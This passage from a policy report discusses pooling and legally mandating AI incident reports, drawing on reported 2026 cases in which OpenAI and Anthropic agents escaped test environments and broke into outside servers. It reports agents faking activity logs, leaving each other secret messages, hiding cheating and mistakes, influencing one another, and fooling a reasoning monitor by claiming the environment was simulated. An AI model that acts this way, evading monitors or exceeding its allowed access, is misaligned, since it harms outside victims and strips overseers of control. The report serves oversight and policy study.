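Companies may also change their minds about causes. In July, Anthropic called its models' break-ins closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models kept saying they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw each piece of evidence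 alone were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors (such as training), contextual factors (such as the task and tools) and cognitive errors. Anthropic's explanation had shifted from contextual factors to cognitive errors. Anthropic didn't find a single root cause in training, though adding more alignment exercises seemed to reduce the biased reasoning.

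The OECD's automated monitor had recorded the July version. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry dated 1 September, groups the three break-ins and attributes them to misconfigured test environments. A pool would need a way to amend such records, as banks amend theirs by resubmitting their loss histories every quarter.

### What earlier sharing could have changed

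All four of Anthropic's break-ins came to light because of OpenAI's disclosure. That disclosure prompted the search that found three of them, and Anthropic found the fourth while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator that was going to investigate the first three. It is less certain whether disclosures led to the other discoveries. Hugging Face published its account three days before OpenAI noticed anything, but OpenAI says its own security alert started the investigation. Meta, Google and OpenAI disclosed further incidents after July, but they may have found them independently.

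The transcripts of the April break-in had been available for about three months. Once Anthropic looked, it found all three incidents in about a day. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar again asked the company whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, and who was responsible for reviewing the network logs.

A pool could have warned other developers earlier. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. If OpenAI had reported this to a pool that alerted other developers within a week, Anthropic could have searched its transcripts in early June. That search would probably have found the April break-in and led Anthropic to close the connection. This might have prevented the break-in by Anthropic's internal research model, which the Casar letter dates to June.

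This assumes that OpenAI would have recognised the event as worth reporting, which is doubtful. The leaders who handled the outage in July didn't know about the message board, and they let testing resume without understanding what the agents had been doing. If the people who file reports were also unaware, the pool would have had no warning to pass on.

A simple reporting trigger could help, such as "an agent reached a network that its test was supposed to block." An engineer could check this almost as easily as whether an air bag opened, and could report it without deciding whether it was significant. The May event and all four of Anthropic's break-ins would have met that trigger. AISI's case would not have, because AISI had allowed the access. The form would therefore need a second trigger for actions outside the scope of the task.

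The later incidents are a reason not to expect too much from warnings. Anthropic disclosed its break-ins on 30 July, and in August one of its models filed 19 of the 20 visa forms. By 26 August OpenAI had said publicly that seemingly impossible tasks were a cause of the Hugging Face incident. Less than two months later, Trajectory gave agents an impossible task while they could still reach a real company's website. Trajectory had a reason to set such a task, because it was testing for misalignment, but it also needed to contain the agents. A collecting body would have to check whether developers acted on its alerts.

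### The chance of seeing a pattern

Each incident in the table was serious enough to be worth investigating on its own. Engineers may not take subtler behaviour seriously until they see a second case, and a pool is more likely to contain one than any single contributor's records.

Suppose agents secretly edit their own activity logs once in every 2 million runs, and six developers each make 1 million runs a month. As with near misses in aviation, the expected number of reports, m, is the number of runs times the rate of these edits times the share that monitors catch.

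If cases are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least two reports is

1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m)

With perfect monitoring, the expected number of reports is 0.5 a month for each developer and 3 a month for the pool. If monitors catch only 30% of cases, those figures fall to 0.15 and 0.9.

| Who sees at least two cases in a month | Monitors catch every case | Monitors catch 30% |
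|---|---|---|
| A particular developer | 9% | 1% |
| At least one of the six, working separately | 43% | 6% |
| The pool | 80% | 23% |

The pool does better than six separate developers because it can combine two cases from different companies. It also finds the pattern sooner. With perfect monitoring, the average wait for a second case is four months at one developer and 20 days in the pool. If monitoring catches 30% of cases, the waits are about 13 months and a little over two months.

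Doubling the share of cases that monitors catch, from 30% to 60%, would raise the pool's chance from 23% to 54%, exactly as doubling the number of runs would. If monitors still caught 30% of cases, the pool would need 20 million runs a month instead of 6 million to bring its chance back to 80%.

Smaller developers would gain more from pooling. If one developer made 5 million of the 6 million runs, it would have a 71% chance of seeing two cases on its own, assuming perfect monitoring, and joining the pool would add only nine percentage points. A developer with 200,000 runs would raise its chance from about 0.5% to 80%. Among cyber insurers, too, the company with the most data had the least reason to share it.

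### Comparing models without counting runs

These calculations need the number of runs, which developers may not want to share. Drug regulators have a similar problem because they receive reports of side effects without always knowing how many people took the drug. One of their solutions is the *proportional reporting ratio*, which compares the mix of side effects reported for one drug with the mix reported for all the others.

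For AI, suppose a pool has 200 reports about one model, and 12 of them describe it deleting files without permission. Of 1,000 reports about other models, 15 describe the same thing. The ratio is

(12 / 200) / (15 / 1,000) = 0.06 / 0.015 = 4

Unauthorised deletion is therefore four times as common among reports about this model as among reports about the rest. The figure is imprecise because there are so few cases, and its 95% confidence interval is about 1.9 to 8.4. In 2001, Evans, Waller and Davis proposed a rule of thumb for drugs: a ratio deserves attention if it is at least 2, rests on at least three cases and has a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce. Here it is about 15, so the ratio for this model would easily qualify.

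The ratio shows where to look, but it doesn't measure how often a model deletes files. If a model misbehaves in every way ten times as often as its competitors, its mix of reports is the same as theirs and all its ratios are 1. The ratio can also change when the behaviour hasn't. If a news story about rude answers brings in another 200 reports about the same model, deletions go from 12 of 200 reports to 12 of 400, and the ratio drops to 2.

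A pool covering 20 models and 50 kinds of behaviour would also have to calculate 1,000 ratios. If chance alone pushes 1% of them past the threshold, ten will be false alarms, so someone has to read the reports behind every ratio that passes it. NHTSA's analysts had the same trouble telling chance from a real defect.

### Where these sums go wrong

The calculations assume that reports are comparable across developers. If two developers each have 100 cases, and one catches 60 while the other catches 10, the more careful developer appears six times as dangerous.

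Testing each developer's monitors on known cases is one way to correct for this. Anthropic tried several monitors on its three main break-ins. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, while the classifiers that block dangerous actions in its coding product would have stopped two of the three. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

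OpenAI found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors were not running on that test at the time. OpenAI had since used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, so the result may not carry over to a new kind of failure.

A second monitor can help estimate how many cases nobody has seen. Suppose one monitor finds 40 cases, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second monitor found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%, so its 30 cases suggest a total of about 100. This works only if the monitors make independent mistakes. If the same persuasive reasoning causes both to miss the same cases, the true total is higher.

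Developers would also have to measure exposure in the same way. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found break-ins in six of them, or one in 23,500. Its later search covered about 481 million transcripts, including training and many tests unrelated to security, and found break-ins in seven, or one in 69 million. In AISI's test, where internet access was always on, the model exceeded its scope in about one run in five. These figures are correct, but they can't be meaningfully compared because they cover different kinds of runs.

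The value of pooling also depends on how much the models differ. In Anthropic's simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Pooling these results would produce an average that describes none of the three models. In the log-editing example, suppose all the expected cases come from one developer's model. That developer then has an 80% chance of seeing two cases on its own, so pooling doesn't improve detection. Pooling improves detection most when different models share a failure. It also lets other developers learn of a failure that their models don't have yet.

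Publicity distorts the timing of reports. Anthropic's first three break-ins happened over several months, but the company discovered them all on 24 July because it had just read about OpenAI's. A chart based on discovery dates would show a sudden outbreak in July. Insurers record both the date of a loss and the date it enters the accounts, and a pool of AI reports would need to do the same.

Agents can also copy each other, so their failures aren't independent. One OpenAI agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authorisation, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Others refused to take part. OpenAI found that agents' messages began to influence how other agents behaved and reasoned. The agents also divided up the work, with some looking for security flaws, some for login details, and others coordinating. A pool that counted each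 agent as a separate incident would greatly exaggerate how often such attacks start.

Copying makes a pool less likely to contain any cases at all. Suppose the average is still one case in 2 million runs, but cases come in groups of ten. A pool of 6 million runs would then contain 0.3 groups on average, with a 26% chance of at least one group and about a 4% chance of two or more.

Concealment is the hardest problem to correct for, because monitors may be least likely to catch the worst behaviour. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its four break-ins. But when its researchers questioned Mythos 5 about the possible harm, the model admitted more if they told it that outside observers wouldn't see the answers. In some of OpenAI's six incidents, models tried to hide mistakes or cheating. If monitors miss every case in which an agent hides what it did, a pool of any size will record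 none of them.

### How well press reports track the real trend

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the public databases can do the same job as mandatory reports. They borrowed from disease surveillance, where officials have to act on incomplete case counts. They placed each type of AI incident in one of six phases, from no known cases, through rapid expansion, to rare and under control. They corrected the counts for late reporting, growth in use and media attention.

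They tested this on automated vehicles, for which California requires companies to report every collision in testing and the miles driven. If press-based counts were reliable, they would have risen and fallen with the official ones. The correlation between the AI Incident Database's monthly counts and the official counts was only 0.12, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Allowing for a two-month delay raised it to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant. The two sources put a month in the same phase 15% of the time, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

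The official data showed five shifts in the number of collisions, and the press-based data showed two of them. The database had no incidents in 57% of the months from 2014 to early 2025, though companies had reported at least one collision in every month since January 2019.

Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while mileage grew, so incidents per mile appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues attribute the counts to growth in use rather than growing danger. But the decline in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the data are also consistent with no change.

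The researchers think that experts can still get useful information from press reports by reading them closely. Using the database's articles, they identified Waymo's arrival in California, Cruise's expansion and Cruise's withdrawal as the points when the risk changed. This is weak evidence for expert panels, because the researchers already knew what had happened. They also describe their main comparison as covering 85 months, but the period they give, January 2019 to February 2025, is only 74 months.

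They also applied the method to deepfakes, for which no official count exists. They estimated exposure from the number of people who had bookmarked deepfake software on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Adjusted for exposure, the risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw number of incidents surged. The result held when they varied their assumptions, but bookmarks measure interest in the software, not how often people use it to deceive.

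This criticism of press-based counts comes partly from McGregor, a co-author who began work on the AI Incident Database and so has good reason to want such counts to work. The test covered only vehicles. Press counts might do better for other kinds of AI, but they would probably do worse for agents in private tests. Reporters can find out about a robotaxi crash because it happens on a public street, but no newspaper could have covered Anthropic's January break-in before Anthropic found it in August.

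## AI incident laws and guidance: what must be reported, when and to whom

A legal duty to report could reveal failures in private tests that the press can't see. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, AI developers already had such duties in California and the EU, but it was unclear whether either covered the break-in. New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect in 2027, and the US government has published voluntary guidance with a much wider definition of an incident.

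### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is usually called SB 53. Under the text in the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a *frontier developer* is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It must tell the governor's Office of Emergency Services about any *critical safety incident*. There are four kinds:

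1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

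A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

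Only the fourth kind of incident can be a near miss. For example, if an agent tries to steal $2 billion and the bank blocks the transfer, the developer doesn't have to report the attempt unless the agent also deceived the developer.

The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no penalty under this law.

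The reporting form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers don't have to give the model version, which safeguards were active, or the number of runs. An analyst would need all of these to compare incidents or calculate an incident rate.

Members of the public can also file reports, though the office doesn't have to review them. Public reports could matter because, in a study of AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest.

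Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that if a company must report on its risk assessments but the law sets no minimum standard for them, the company has a reason to skip or weaken the assessments. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish and follow a plan for assessing such risks, but each company writes its own plan.

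Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the state can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". The public will see only anonymised, combined information in an annual report. The first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

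If that report contains no incidents, readers won't know whether none happened or companies didn't report them. The law gives the office no power to inspect developers' logs to find out. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

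Employees may also report incidents that their company doesn't. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe the company has broken the law and tell the attorney general. This protects some engineers if their employer hides a reportable incident, but not if it keeps quiet about one the law doesn't cover.

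A spokeswoman for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that officials had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats change. The law requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. These recommendations don't have to cover the definition of an incident, so the legislature would have to widen it on its own initiative. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI now supports a stronger law.

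### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same four kinds of incident as California's law and uses the same size thresholds and the same short form.

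The deadline is much stricter. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, again only for large developers.

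Reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which also regulates insurers. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it operates a model in New York without a current statement. It will also publish a list of the companies that have filed, just as insurers' combined reports show which insurers are taking part.

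The office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes. A week later the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

New York's office can also make regulations, and the Act allows it to consider further reporting requirements, including information about what happens after an incident. It could probably use this power to ask for the model version, the cause and the number of runs without a new law. It is less clear that it could require reports of near misses, because regulations would not change the Act's definition of an incident. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal from some New York lawmakers for independent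 audits and more authority to examine how companies develop models.

In New York, as in California, the public can't obtain incident reports through public records requests. But New York's office must consider passing reports to the attorney general, who can sue the company that sent them. Aviation regulators avoided this risk by having pilots report to NASA, which can't punish them. Neither state's law gives the reports a privilege like the one for hospitals' safety analyses, so plaintiffs may try to obtain them through the courts. New York's first annual summary is due in January 2028.

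Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315, that uses the same definition of a critical safety incident, according to Arnold and Llerena. The law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

The states' shared definition should make their records easier to combine, but an event that a developer reports to both California and New York will appear in both states' totals. Readers can't remove the duplicate because the published figures are anonymous, but state officials could find it by matching the original reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York's office can send reports to other governmental bodies. California allows sharing with "appropriate state agencies",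 but it is unclear whether these include another state's agencies.

### The EU's two duties

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting rules for AI systems in sensitive uses and for the most capable general-purpose models.

Article 73 covers *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. The company that provides the system must report serious incidents, but not near misses, to the authorities of the country where they happened. Under the definition Sidhu and colleagues quote, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

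The Article 73 reporting duty has little practical effect for now, because almost no system is legally high-risk until the high-risk rules apply. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The second duty, in Article 55, has applied since August 2025. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine companies that break this duty up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

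Article 55 sets no number of days, but the code of practice for general-purpose models does. Companies can sign the code as a way of showing that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI has done so. The code's deadlines for a first report are close to those of Article 73, with one important addition:

| Result of the incident | Article 73 | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
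| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

The code also requires much more detail than the American states do. A company must describe the chain of events, the model involved and the causes as far as it knows them. It must include related patterns it has noticed, such as near misses, so some near misses reach the AI Office as background to a serious incident. The company must update the AI Office on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

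Not much of this information reaches other developers. GovAI points out that the EU rules don't require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry, and don't require an independent investigation. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU if they sign agreements to protect it. American officials could therefore learn about an American company's incident from the Commission.

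### US federal guidance and the White House accord

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The four most relevant to a pool are collecting and keeping evidence, coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government, and sharing information publicly.

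The agencies recommend that each company decide in advance what counts as a control incident or a near miss, and how to score its severity. They also recommend that each company have a channel for outsiders to report incidents. This would help in cases like the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim noticed the attack before the developer did.

State law could make the federal guidance binding. California's emergency office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's reporting rules if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses the alternative and then fails to meet it violates California law. The federal document doesn't have to provide for reports to California, so the state could miss reports it would otherwise receive. New York has a similar option but requires developers to send its office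 a copy of any incident report that the federal standards require.

The White House has also obtained voluntary commitments from companies, which signed its Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of these deadlines is for reporting incidents, though the standards could include reporting rules.

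### The Hugging Face break-in, clause by clause

The break-in, in which OpenAI's agents left a closed test and attacked another company's servers, gives a different result under each set of rules:

| Rule | Did the break-in qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California: weights stolen or altered, causing death or injury | No | It injured nobody |
| California: harm from a catastrophic risk | No | It was a cyberattack without human oversight, but far too small |
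| California: loss of control causing death or injury | No | OpenAI lost control of the agents, but they injured nobody |
| California: deception that shows a higher catastrophic risk | Disputed | It depends on whom the agents deceived and how much risk this showed |
| New York and Illinois | Not in force | The definition is the same as California's |
| EU, Article 73 | No | The agents were not a high-risk system |
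| EU, Article 55 and the code | Arguable | The code lists cyberattacks, but one of the models was unreleased |
| Federal guidance: control incident | Yes | The agents took significant actions that nobody had directed |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told the August hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether this incident met the fourth definition.

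Arnold and Llerena went through that definition in July. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI but couldn't tell, because nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the evaluator METR published its investigation. According to Mission Local, METR found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes the case for deception considerably stronger than it was when Snow spoke on 10 August, but the agents may have been trying to fool the test's scoring rather than OpenAI's monitoring.

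The law's exception for tests probably doesn't apply. The text excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, though Mission Local describes the law as covering events outside any evaluation. OpenAI designed this evaluation to measure hacking. The public broadcaster KQED reports that the company had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

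Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to meet. The break-in caused limited financial damage, far short of the threshold of $1 billion or 50 casualties. But the clause only requires the behaviour to demonstrate a higher risk of such a disaster, and an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control are two of the three kinds of conduct in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI and the state could reasonably have concluded either that the condition was met or that it wasn't, which is a serious weakness in a rule meant to tell companies when to report.

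State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. SB 1047's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, which fits the break-in much better. But the event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so the same argument could have arisen.

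The deadlines made little difference, because OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 19 July and announced it publicly two days later, before any of the deadlines would have passed. Counting from 19 July, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 22 July, the EU code's five days on 24 July and California's 15 days on 3 August. An earlier start date could have mattered more. In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen an agent on the internet without permission. If that event had been reportable, the 72 hours could have begun then under New York's "reasonable belief" standard, more than a month before the break-in.

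OpenAI notified EU authorities about the break-in, according to GovAI. The European definition is also mostly about harm, but its thresholds are far lower than California's. Serious harm to one company's property is enough, without proof of deception. If the agents gained access to personal data, the clause on fundamental rights might also apply. The code sets a separate deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which removes some of the remaining doubt for signatories.

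OpenAI may have notified the authorities to be safe, so the notification doesn't prove that it had a legal duty to do so. As The Next Web points out, the duties in Article 55 begin once a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. The AI Act also exempts most testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions, and it is debatable whether a test that reaches the real world by accident counts. Agents built on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and the Commission would have a stronger claim if OpenAI was already offering that model in the EU.

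OpenAI filed another EU report after its agents hijacked a German wiki in May. Reuters linked the company to the incident in September. The Next Web says outside researchers discovered it after all the monitoring in place had missed it. The EU therefore has records of at least two incidents that fell outside California's law, but it has the second only because outsiders noticed the incident.

The break-in almost certainly meets the federal definitions, because the agents crossed limits that OpenAI had set, nobody had directed them to, and the result was significant. The unauthorised internet access in May would have been at least a control near-miss. But the agencies published these definitions three months after the break-in.

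### What each regime can add to a pool

A pool intended to give early warning of misalignment would need reports from internal use and testing, where developers run their newest models, and from near misses. The regimes cover these unevenly:

| Regime | Near misses | Internal use | Testing | Can the records be added together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Only deception that shows a higher catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, except tests designed to elicit the deception | Partly: one definition, but duplicates, little detail and no exposure |
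| EU, Article 73 | No | Yes, for high-risk systems | Only in real-world conditions | Partly, once the rules apply: one definition, but reports go to different countries |
| EU, Article 55 and the code | Only as background to a serious incident | Doubtful for models never released | Doubtful for models never released | Mostly, within the EU: one template and one recipient, but no exposure |
| Federal guidance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not yet: voluntary, with no common severity scale |

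The guidance with the widest coverage is voluntary, and most binding rules apply only after harm has occurred. Records from different regimes can't simply be added together, because the regimes define reportable incidents differently. A death caused by an AI hiring or medical system might be a serious incident in the EU but not a critical safety incident in California, unless someone had lost control of a frontier model or a model had contributed to a catastrophe. A deceptive model that hurt nobody might be reportable in California but not in the EU.

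### How wide should the trigger be?

A narrow trigger keeps the number of reports manageable. Suppose a developer makes 500 million agent runs a month and an agent oversteps its limits in a trivial way once in every 100,000 runs. If the law required a report each time, the developer would file 5,000 a month. Sidhu and colleagues warn that large volumes of alerts already create extra work for the people who check them, and NHTSA has received more reports than its staff can read. An emergency office, in particular, needs to notice quickly if people are in danger.

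Narrow reporting triggers also limit legal exposure, since a plaintiff might obtain any report a company files. A wide trigger could discourage monitoring, since a company that looks harder for failures has more to report. Arnold and Llerena, who favour wider triggers, acknowledge that under the current voluntary system, open companies attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

The time it takes to file a report is a weaker objection. NHTSA's estimates for automated-vehicle crashes work out to about two hours per report. Investigating why an agent misbehaved takes far longer than describing a crash, but the states require only a date and a few sentences, and a company would presumably want to investigate a serious failure anyway.

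The best argument for a wider trigger is that even without a reporting law, a government would almost certainly learn about a disaster that killed 50 people. Arnold and Llerena add that the present rules in effect put investigation before reporting. Someone usually has to investigate an event to decide whether it shows deception or a higher catastrophic risk, but a report is meant to tell the government that there is something to investigate. Arnold and Llerena would still have developers report loss of control and deception, but also events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or reveal a security failure.

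Some of these categories would still depend on judgement, because "unexpected" is not much easier to apply than "significant". A trigger that requires less judgement, such as an agent reaching a network that its test was supposed to block, would lead to fewer disputes.

Arnold and Llerena also suggest ways to limit the burden. Most events could go into periodic reports, and companies could combine and anonymise some of them. If a fast report would distract staff from stopping an incident, the company could send a simple notice first and the details later. These suggestions address the complaint about noise fairly well, because an emergency office would not have to treat every report as an emergency. They do less to reduce legal exposure, since a periodic report can still be evidence in court.

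Combined reports would also be less useful to a pool. If six developers each send a quarterly total of "unexpected agent behaviour", nobody can tell whether the totals include the same failure, just as NHTSA's analysts couldn't find the ignition defect in totals for steering and engines. Developers could report minor events less often and still submit a separate record for each one.

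## What a statistical plan for AI incidents would contain

No AI reporting rule yet requires both near misses and exposure counts to be reported in a common format, but most parts of such a rule exist somewhere. Some are already used in AI or another industry, and others are published proposals. The rest are inferences from the experience of insurers, banks, airlines, hospitals and carmakers, and nobody has tried them on AI.

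Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine industries and described each system by seven choices. A pool for early warning of misalignment could settle them like this:

| Choice | Options | Answer for an AI plan | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability | Learning, with a separate system for accountability | Published proposal |
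| Who submits and receives reports | Companies, employees, users, victims, third parties, governments | Developers, hosts and deployers report to an independent body | Published proposal for the reporters, inference for the recipient |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety, including events that also breach security | Inference |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Near misses and harm | Published proposal |
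| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory | Existing practice for serious harm, published proposal for near misses |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Existing practice in aviation |
| What happens after a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Sharing, audits and limited disclosure | Existing practice in insurance |

The choice of goal affects most of the other design choices. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both learning and accountability, because companies are less willing to volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can fine them. They suggest that governments with both aims may need more than one system.

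GovAI makes seven recommendations for AI in particular:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to a particular agent.
5. Specify which data frontier developers must preserve.
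6. Pilot safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences, to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

None of the seven proposals includes exposure counts. If a government adopted all of them, analysts would have much better reports but still couldn't calculate incident rates.

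### Who would report

The reporting duties in California and New York fall on frontier developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that a computing-power threshold can't account for AI agents, whose risk depends on their autonomy, tools and where people deploy them. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, also have trouble seeing what those models do on other people's computers. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover the whole deployment supply chain.

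One way to do this, by inference, is to assign each reporting duty to whoever holds the relevant records. A developer would report on training, testing, internal use and its own products. A host, meaning a company that runs open models for customers, would report what its monitors catch. A deployer would report what the agent did to its business. For example, if a bank's agent pays the wrong supplier, the bank knows that nobody authorised the payment, while the developer may see only an ordinary payment command.

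Aviation already collects reports from several sources. According to the full version of Wei and Heim's study, the Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. In its database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. CSET also proposes giving the public an easy way to report AI incidents alongside the compulsory system.

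More reporters would mean more duplicate reports, so each agent run would need an identifier that both the developer and the deployer could quote. At present, even the model involved can be unknown. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or underlying model. Sidhu and colleagues read the published safety frameworks of 11 developers and found explicit provision for downstream attribution in only two, Microsoft's and NVIDIA's.

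Even a broad plan would miss incidents involving people who run downloaded models on private computers and do not intend to report them. Analysts should therefore treat any count of incidents for open-weight models as a minimum.

Small companies need lighter reporting duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York's incident-reporting duty applies to frontier developers whatever their revenue, though the state exempts universities (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026). An AI plan could excuse small hosts and deployers from periodic reports but still require them to report serious events. The threshold for this exemption should be set in agent runs rather than revenue, because a start-up with little revenue can run many agents.

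Matias and Zhang also recommend infrastructure that makes reporting easier. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for a national reporting hub, says the form should "allow maximum information but require as little as possible". Software could fill in many fields, such as the model version and the tools available, from the agent's logs.

### Three tiers of reports

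A single trigger can't serve both an emergency office and a statistician. The plan could have three:

| Report | When a company files it | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
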